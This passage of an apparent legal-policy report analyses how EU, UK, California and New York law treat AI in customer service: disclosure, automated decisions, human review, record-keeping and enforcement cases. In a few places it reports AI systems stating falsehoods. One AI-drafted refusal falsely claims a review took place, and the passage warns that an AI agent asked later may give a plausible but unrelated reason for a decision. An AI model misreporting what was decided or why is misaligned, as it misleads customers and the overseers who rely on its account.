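Companies could try to turn disclosure into a defense by arguing that customers know AI makes mistakes. Aesthetify argued this, but the Hamm court replied that general experience does not show that customers know it. The judges thought that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. Google made a similar argument in Munich about AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had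 falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a regional court rejected Google's argument on June 9, 2026.

A more specific warning might carry more weight. For example, "I can't confirm refund terms, so please wait for an email from our billing team" tells a customer not to rely on the answer yet. A general warning about mistakes leaves her to guess which answers are wrong, and the experiments on warning labels suggest she would probably believe the wrong ones anyway.

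Hiding the AI can still bring separate penalties. It can also strengthen a customer's claim if she relied on the reply because she thought an employee had checked it.

### Wrong information and adverse decisions

In *Moffatt*, the chatbot gave the wrong information, but people refused the refund, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether software may decide a customer's case. It compared what the chatbot had said with the airline's policy and calculated what the difference had cost the customer.

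The woman with the $80 fee has a different complaint, which is that she never agreed to the terms and nobody considered that objection. The AI agent correctly explained the charge, and the billing system correctly applied its thirty-day limit. The only false words were "after review" in the refusal, so a claim like Moffatt's could succeed only if she had lost money by relying on them. If she is right about the terms, contract law may entitle her to the money whoever refused it. A right to an explanation or a human review would help her make that case but would not guarantee that she won.

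### When EU law restricts automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

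Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to decisions made without AI. A fixed thirty-day rule falls outside the AI Act because it involves no inference, but applying it still means processing a customer's data automatically. Whether Article 22 covers the result depends on how serious the result is and what part people played in it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union widened what counts as a decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay a debt and sent the score to a bank, which refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get an explanation from neither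 company, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

The Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score for a company to "draw strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. A vendor that sends fraud scores to shops could be in SCHUFA's position if the shops block nearly everyone it flags and the block affects customers seriously enough.

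In February 2025 the Court explained what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she would not be able to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

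For example, a lender could say, "We refused the loan because you missed two payments in the past year. The system would have approved it if you had missed only one." The applicant can then check whether she missed two. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

### Whether the digital omnibus has changed these rules

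Only the AI Act package of the EU's digital omnibus has become law. It has been in force since July 2026 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The package that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Customers would have lost the argument, available to them now, that a company with staff available did not need to automate. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that governments appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft, dated May 27 (Council of the EU, 2026), reworded the article but kept it as a right not to be subject to automated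 decisions and preserved human intervention.

Governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects Parliament to do so in February. The existing Article 22 and both rulings therefore still apply in December 2026.

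### Other duties to inform and explain

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance. A company that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Anyone significantly harmed by the decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these duties can apply even if a person makes the final decision.

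Customers will have to wait for both duties because they depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers postponed from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The Council approved the delay on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, when the automated decision rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, companies can generally make significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", which makes it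 harder for a company to rely on an employee who only clicks to confirm.

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the rules must give notice before they use automated technology for a significant decision, explain its use on request, and usually let people opt out. A business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

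### Which customer service decisions are serious enough

| Decision | Serious enough for Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Within California's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to refund an $80 fee | Usually not | No | No |
| Refusing a phone contract because of a credit score | It can be | Yes, if AI produced the score | Only if the contract involves credit, such as installments |
| Refusing a loan | Yes | Yes, if AI assessed the applicant's creditworthiness | Yes, but most bank customer data is exempt |
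| Closing a bank account | Probably | Not if the AI only detects fraud | Probably, with the same exemption |
| Cutting off a home's electricity | Probably | Usually not | No |
| Closing a shop's loyalty account | Usually not | No | No |

Closing a bank account ends a contract and can stop someone from receiving wages or paying rent. Yet two of the laws in the table have exceptions that can exclude it. Banks often close accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the AI Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk category for credit. California's rules include deposit accounts, but the underlying privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

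The amount of money involved does not reliably show whether a decision has a significant effect. The Austrian phone contract cost only €10 a month, though the Court was asked about the explanation and did not set a threshold for significance. Someone refused a phone contract is also denied a service, while a customer who is charged a disputed $80 fee loses the money but keeps the service. That customer would have a better argument that the effect was significant if losing the $80 meant she could not pay her rent.

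Judging each decision separately can miss a large combined loss. A company whose thirty-day rule wrongly denies 50,000 customers $80 each keeps $4 million of their money, even if none of the refusals is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Consumer law and collective lawsuits are better suited to that problem than an individual right to an explanation.

### Does a handoff make the decision human?

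A decision is still automated if the human agent who delivers it cannot change it, though companies may assume that his joining the conversation makes it human. In the fee dispute, the agent could not override the billing system, so he only passed on its decision. If the same thing happened with a closed bank account, the company could not credibly claim that his presence took the decision outside Article 22.

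The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a stronger version of the same defense in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualified them to judge the cases.

A decision is harder to classify when the human agent can disagree with the AI but almost never does. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't directly settle cases where an employee follows their own company's software. Its reasoning is still relevant, because the customer is equally unprotected if the employee adopts every recommendation.

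People often follow wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. If a bank's software wrongly recommended closing 100 accounts, reviewers who performed like the least experienced radiologists would keep about 20 of them open.

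Reviewers may do better with a billing dispute than with a difficult radiology image. People also don't always defer more to software than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants, including civil servants in one of them, followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer who defers equally to software and to experts still isn't checking the case.

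Customer service adds pressures that these experiments lacked. An agent who accepts the software's recommendation can move on to the next customer, while one who rejects it may have to write a justification and explain a refund to a manager. If the company also measures how many conversations agents finish per hour, they have good reason to agree with the software even when they have doubts.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are often unable to do the checking expected of them. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed system look safe. Green argued that institutions should justify using an algorithm at all, and show that the proposed oversight works, before relying on it. Before a company lets software recommend account closures, then, it would need to test whether its reviewers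 catch the software's errors.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared front-line operators to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to a failure can be blamed for it even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

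A human agent who delivers an automated refusal is in a similar position. The customer gets angry with him, gives him a low rating and may name him in her complaint. His manager can point out that he pressed "send". The person who approved the thirty-day rule and the team that bought the drafting software take no part in the conversation.

Elish's argument is more about blame than about who pays. Courts normally hold an employer liable for what its staff do in the course of their work, so the customer would sue the company and not the human agent. But the company can still discipline him. Sometimes he deserves it, for example if he had the time and authority to correct a false refusal and didn't read it. To judge whether he does, the company needs to know what he saw, how long he had and what he could change.

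### Signs of meaningful human review

A review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, the information and the time to change the result. An auditor can look for evidence of this:

- The reviewer can reverse the decision, or can pass it to someone who will consider the case and has that power. The billing system's permissions show this better than a job description does.
- The reviewer sees the customer's own argument and the underlying facts, as well as the AI's recommendation.
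- The reviewer's workload leaves enough time to read them. Someone with 200 closures to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.
- The written reasons answer the customer's argument. "Policy applied correctly" does not answer a claim that she never agreed to the policy.
- Reviewers catch mistaken recommendations that an auditor has planted among the real ones.

The share of recommendations that reviewers reverse can mislead. If they approve 500 in a row, the software may be excellent or nobody may be checking. To tell which, an auditor needs an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose that estimate is 2%. Perfect reviewers would reverse about 10 of the 500 on average, and the chance that there was nothing to reverse is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them is a more direct test, and it works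 even when real errors are too rare to count.

Companies can also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, although people disliked the ones that helped most. A bank could reasonably require this extra effort for account closures, but not for every late fee.

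### The record of who said and decided what

An outsider can't reconstruct a decision from the chat alone, because the chat may show a refusal but not the rule behind it. For each message, the company should record who or what wrote it, who sent it, any changes to a draft and how long the draft was open. For each decision, it should record the rule or model version, the data used, the result, the person who approved the rule and anyone who could have overridden the decision. It should also keep the notices and labels the customer saw.

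The record for the fee dispute could look like this, supposing that the human agent is Daniel and that he later passes the case to a supervisor:

| Time | What happened | Who composed and sent it | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 | Explanation of the $80 charge, under the label "AI" | AI agent, using version 7 of the fee terms | No decision |
| 2:06 | "I never agreed to those terms. I want a person." | Customer | No decision |
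| 2:20 | Sympathetic reply | AI drafted it; Daniel changed one sentence and sent it after 40 seconds | No decision |
| 2:23 | Refund request | Daniel | The thirty-day rule rejected it in under a second because the charge was 34 days old. The head of billing approved the rule in 2025. Daniel could not override it. |
| 2:25 | Refusal "after review" | AI drafted it; Daniel sent it unchanged after two seconds | The same rule; nobody had considered her argument |
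| Thursday, 11:10 | Refund of $80, with reasons | Supervisor | Supervisor, who could override the rule and found no evidence that the customer had accepted the terms |

Tuesday's entries show that the refusal was false when Daniel sent it and that he spent two seconds on it. They also show that he could not have granted the refund, so disciplining him for refusing it would be unfair. Only the supervisor's entry records a human decision about the customer's argument.

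The company should record the reason for a decision when the system makes it. If the company asks an AI agent weeks later why the refund failed, the agent may give a plausible explanation unrelated to the thirty-day rule that blocked it. The explanation may also be wrong if the company has since updated the rule and kept only the new version.

Customer service chats may contain details about illness or debt, so keeping them all indefinitely would create a privacy risk. The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a customer may have years to bring a contract claim. A company can keep the record of a decision until the deadline for a claim has passed and delete unrelated personal details sooner.

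Customers should be able to get a copy too. In the EU, they can already request their personal data under the GDPR. Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had said, but a customer who hears the same promise from a voice agent cannot take one.

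## What regulators and courts have acted on

Regulators have acted against companies that claimed AI was doing work that people actually did, and customers have sued over AI that listened to their calls. Hardly anyone has brought a case because a helpdesk's AI passed for a person. A search of regulators' announcements, law firms' bulletins, a policy tracker and news coverage up to early December 2026 turned up no public action under California's SB 1001, the Utah and Maine disclosure laws, or Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. The search could have missed an unreported local lawsuit or an unpublished warning letter from a regulator.

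These cases come closest:

| Case | Conduct, as alleged or found | Legal basis | Stage and sum | Was hiding the AI a charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating (FTC, 2014) | Passed off computer-generated messages as interest from real members | FTC Act and a law on online subscriptions | Settled for $616,165 | Yes, the main one |
| CarGurus (New York City, 2026) | Junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot | City consumer law | Suit filed, no judgment | A side charge at most |
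| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Claimed that its AI removed the need for people to take orders | Securities law | Order to stop, no fine | No, the company hid people |
| Founder of Nate (Justice Department and SEC, 2025) | Told investors that AI completed purchases made by workers | Securities and wire fraud | Charged; investors had put in more than $40 million | No, he allegedly hid people |
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Software listened to customer service calls | California wiretap law | Judge refused to dismiss in February 2025; $5,000 per violation at stake | No, the suit is about who was listening |
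| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | A vendor's AI took and recorded restaurant orders | California wiretap law | Judge let wiretap claims proceed in August 2025; $5,000 per violation at stake | A side issue |
| Air AI (FTC, 2025) | Made false claims to people buying its AI and business coaching | FTC Act and two sales rules | Proposed order for $18 million, of which $50,000 is payable | No |

### AI that passed for a person

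The clearest American case about undisclosed automation is from 2014 and concerns dating, not customer service. JDI Dating ran websites where new members with free accounts soon received romantic messages that seemed to come from people nearby, but had to buy a subscription to reply. The FTC alleged that the messages almost always came from "Virtual Cupids", fake profiles the company had created.

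The FTC did not need a special bot law to act here, and the loss was obvious because people had paid to reply to someone who did not exist. Deception about a helpdesk's AI can rarely be linked so clearly to a payment.

New York City's suit against CarGurus, a car comparison website, is the most recent case to mention a misleading chatbot, though the chatbot looks like a secondary issue in the suit. The city's summary, in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), lists the chatbot after junk fees and false advertising, and *CarGurus Sued By New York City For Allegedly Lying About Dealership Prices* (Kalmowitz, 2026) describes the suit as being about misleading vehicle prices.

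The summary also contains no claim that the chatbot posed as a person. A chatbot clearly labeled as AI can still mislead a buyer about the price of a car, so the suit may do little to clarify when failing to disclose an AI is unlawful.

The city can bring such a case even without its proposed rule on automated customer service, because its existing law bans "any deceptive or unconscionable trade practice" in the sale of consumer goods and services. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the city's consumer department can subpoena documents and sue for penalties, repayment to customers and an order to stop the practice. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their customer service chatbots. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC.

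### People who passed for AI

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. The company said publicly that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, found that most orders had required help from human agents, many of them overseas. The system's speech recognition had also belonged to another company for a time. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

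Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, and the SEC sued him. They allege that he told investors the app used AI to buy things without human help, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering the orders by hand. According to prosecutors, the true rate of automation was effectively zero. A conviction would require proof that he meant to deceive.

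In both cases the authorities were protecting investors, not customers. Someone ordering a burger probably lost nothing when an unseen worker corrected the order. Nate's customers had more at stake, because people they didn't know about could have handled their addresses and payment details. The investor cases give customers no money and set no rule about what a company must tell them. A regulator such as the FTC could bring a separate case for customers, but it would have to show that the false claim mattered to them.

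Investors are easier to protect than customers for practical reasons. A company makes its claims to investors in presentations and official filings, which investigators can compare with internal records, while a customer may have only a vague memory of a call. Investors also know exactly how much they invested.

### AI that listens to calls

California's 1967 wiretap law bans outsiders from listening to a call without the consent of everyone on it. People whose calls were intercepted can claim $5,000 per violation even if they lost no money. Customers now use the law to sue companies that supply AI to call centers.

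In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu sued over Google software that transcribes calls and suggests replies to human agents. They argued that Google was an uninvited third party on the line. Google argued that it was only a tool of the company being called, much like a tape recorder. If that is right, there was no third party, because a company may record its own calls with a machine if it follows the rules on recording.

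The judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2025, holding that a vendor counts as a third party if it is capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Google replied that its terms required the client's permission for that, but she thought the capability was enough at this stage. Other judges have asked whether the vendor actually used the recordings for itself, which is much harder for a customer to show before seeing the vendor's records.

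*Taylor v. ConverseNow* applies the same theory to a voice AI agent. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's voice assistant handled the call. She sued ConverseNow, alleging that it intercepted the call and used what she said to improve its own products. In August 2025, a different judge in the same federal court let wiretap claims go forward. At this stage a judge assumes that the customer's account is true, so neither ruling found that a company had broken the law.

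Telling callers about the AI would not necessarily have prevented either suit. A caller who hears "I'm an AI, not a person" doesn't learn from it that an outside company is recording her or may reuse the recording. Article 50(1) wouldn't require a notice for software like Google's, because the software only supports a human agent. A company that serves Californians therefore needs callers' consent to the vendor's role as well as a notice about who is answering. It can reduce the risk further with a contract and a technical setup that prevent the vendor from using calls for its own purposes.

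### Claims made to business buyers

Air AI sold business coaching, access to a "conversational AI" and licenses to resell its services. The FTC (2025) sued the company in August 2025, alleging that since at least February 2023 it had misled buyers by claiming that the AI could replace human customer service representatives and help buyers make large sums. The case was based partly on the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Business Opportunity Rule, which require honest claims about earnings and refunds, according to the National Law Review.

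On March 24, 2026, the FTC filed a proposed settlement with Air AI Technologies and its operators in an Arizona federal court (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies*). The $18 million judgment is largely suspended because the company and its operators can't pay it. They have to pay $50,000 and face a ban on selling business opportunities and on making false claims about any goods or services. None of the bans that the FTC lists requires an AI agent to identify itself.

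The FTC sought to protect mostly small businesses and would-be entrepreneurs. The case was not about their customers, who would also have suffered if a business had replaced its staff with an AI agent that didn't work.

### Why so few cases concern hidden AI

Nobody seems to have enforced SB 1001, which has been in force since July 2019, too long for its newness to be the reason. Its intent test is a better explanation, but it can't explain the lack of cases in Maine or under Article 50(1), where intent doesn't matter.

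Customers who take an AI for a person also have no reason to complain. Suppose a company hides its AI in 100,000 conversations, 1% of those customers find out, and 1% of those who find out report it to a regulator. Regulators would get ten complaints, and if the customers lived in different states, perhaps no office would see more than two. By contrast, a person who gets unwanted calls knows it immediately, without having to discover a deception. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls*, reports a suit over calls to a man who didn't want to sell the dealer his car.

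Customers who find out that an AI answered them often can't sue. They have no right to under SB 1001, and only New York City's consumer department can enforce the city's consumer law, according to Protect Borrowers' *Holding Corporations Accountable by Empowering Everyday New Yorkers* (2026). The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has backed the POWER Act, a bill that would let customers sue. Maine already lets customers sue, but only if they lost money, and customers who mistook an AI for a person usually haven't lost any if its answer was correct.

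California's wiretap suits suggest that the right to sue makes a large difference to enforcement. Both the wiretap law and SB 1001 apply to companies that use AI with Californians. Under the wiretap law, a customer can claim $5,000 without showing a loss, and lawyers can combine thousands of claims in a class action. SB 1001 offers neither, and no comparable suits have appeared under it. The comparison is imperfect because the wiretap law also covers far more conduct.

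Some of the laws are too new to have led to enforcement. Article 50(1) had applied for only four months by December 2026. In the Air AI case, the complaint came about 30 months after the earliest conduct it describes. If a European authority moved at the same speed against a company that broke the rule on its first day, the case would become public in early 2029. Sundaram reports that legislators in 37 states have introduced more than 120 chatbot bills, but that few if any of the state laws passed so far focus on customer service.

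Regulators also resolve some matters before they become public. WilmerHale notes that New York City's department may begin with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice, and can sue if the parties don't settle. A company can easily add a missing AI label before it gets to a lawsuit. When an agency goes to court, it has good reason to put hidden fees first, because it can count the money customers lost.

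### Whether few cases mean wide compliance

Companies might reasonably argue that regulators have found little to punish because disclosure costs little and perhaps most companies already do it. The harm may also be small. A customer who gets the correct opening hours from an undisclosed AI loses very little, and an agency with a limited budget should probably pursue junk fees first.

Both claims may be partly true, but an absence of cases is weak evidence for either, since we would expect few cases even if many companies broke the rules. Suppose the chance of seeing no public case is 95% if nearly everyone complies and 80% if violations are common but hard to detect. Someone who initially thought these two situations equally likely should then raise the probability of wide compliance only from 50% to about 54%. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever violations are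 hard to detect.

Even wide compliance with California's SB 1001 might show little about what customers know, because the law is so narrow that nearly every shop could comply while many customers believed they were writing to a person.

The uncertainty British adults reported in the *RealityTest* survey suggests the problem is common enough to matter. It doesn't show how many companies broke a law, because some of those customers may have missed a notice, and many may have been in places where the law didn't require one. A regulator could measure this directly by contacting a random sample of helpdesks and recording how many disclose their AI.

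The argument about harm is stronger for routine questions than for disputes. If the woman with the $80 fee gives up because she thinks a person has considered her argument, she loses money and never learns why. She won't appear in a count of lawsuits or complaints.

### How counting violations changes the incentive

Suppose a company hides its use of AI in 10,000 conversations with New Yorkers over a year and gains $2 from each, or $20,000 in total, through extra sales and fewer requests for a person. Under New York City's proposed rule, the penalties would be $525 for the first violation, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 for each later one, so the maximum total would depend on what counts as one violation.

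If the company gains *G* from hiding the AI and pays a penalty *F* if caught, hiding the AI is profitable on average when the chance of a penalty is below *G*/*F*.

| What counts as one violation | Maximum penalty | Hiding the AI pays if the chance of a penalty is below |
|---|---|---|
| The whole practice | $525 | 100%, because the gain is always larger |
| Each day, for 365 days | $1,272,075 | 1.6% |
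| Each conversation | $34,994,575 | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,750 |

A single $525 penalty for the whole practice is a trivial cost of doing business, especially for a large company. If the penalty applies to each conversation instead, the possible fine grows along with the gain, so a large company has as much reason to comply as a small one. The EU's cap on fines can also rise with a large company's turnover, but not with the number of customers it misled.

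Making the company repay its gain would not replace a large penalty. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught and would then have to return $20,000 and pay $525, it would pay about $2,050 on average and still come out ahead by almost $18,000.

Counting every conversation can also produce disproportionate penalties. If a software update removed the notice for one afternoon and the AI held 500 conversations, the maximum penalty would be about $1.7 million, even if no customer lost money. Defendants in wiretap suits face the same problem on a larger scale, since a million calls at $5,000 each would come to $5 billion. A company may settle a weak claim rather than risk such a sum. Legislators could avoid this by counting each conversation only when a company knew the notice was missing and left it off.

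Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum. DoorDash agreed to pay New York City over $16 million in penalties and fees to settle a case about the pay of more than 260,000 delivery workers, according to DCWP, the city's consumer department. That is about $62 per worker, on top of roughly $440 each in restitution. The case involved different laws, but if the city settled a hidden-AI case for $62 per conversation, hiding the AI would be profitable on average whenever the chance of a penalty was below about 3%.

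With no public action under SB 1001 in more than seven years, a company could easily believe its own chance of facing action is lower than that. Regulators can raise that chance without waiting for complaints by having staff open a few hundred chats, ask who is answering, and keep the transcripts as evidence.
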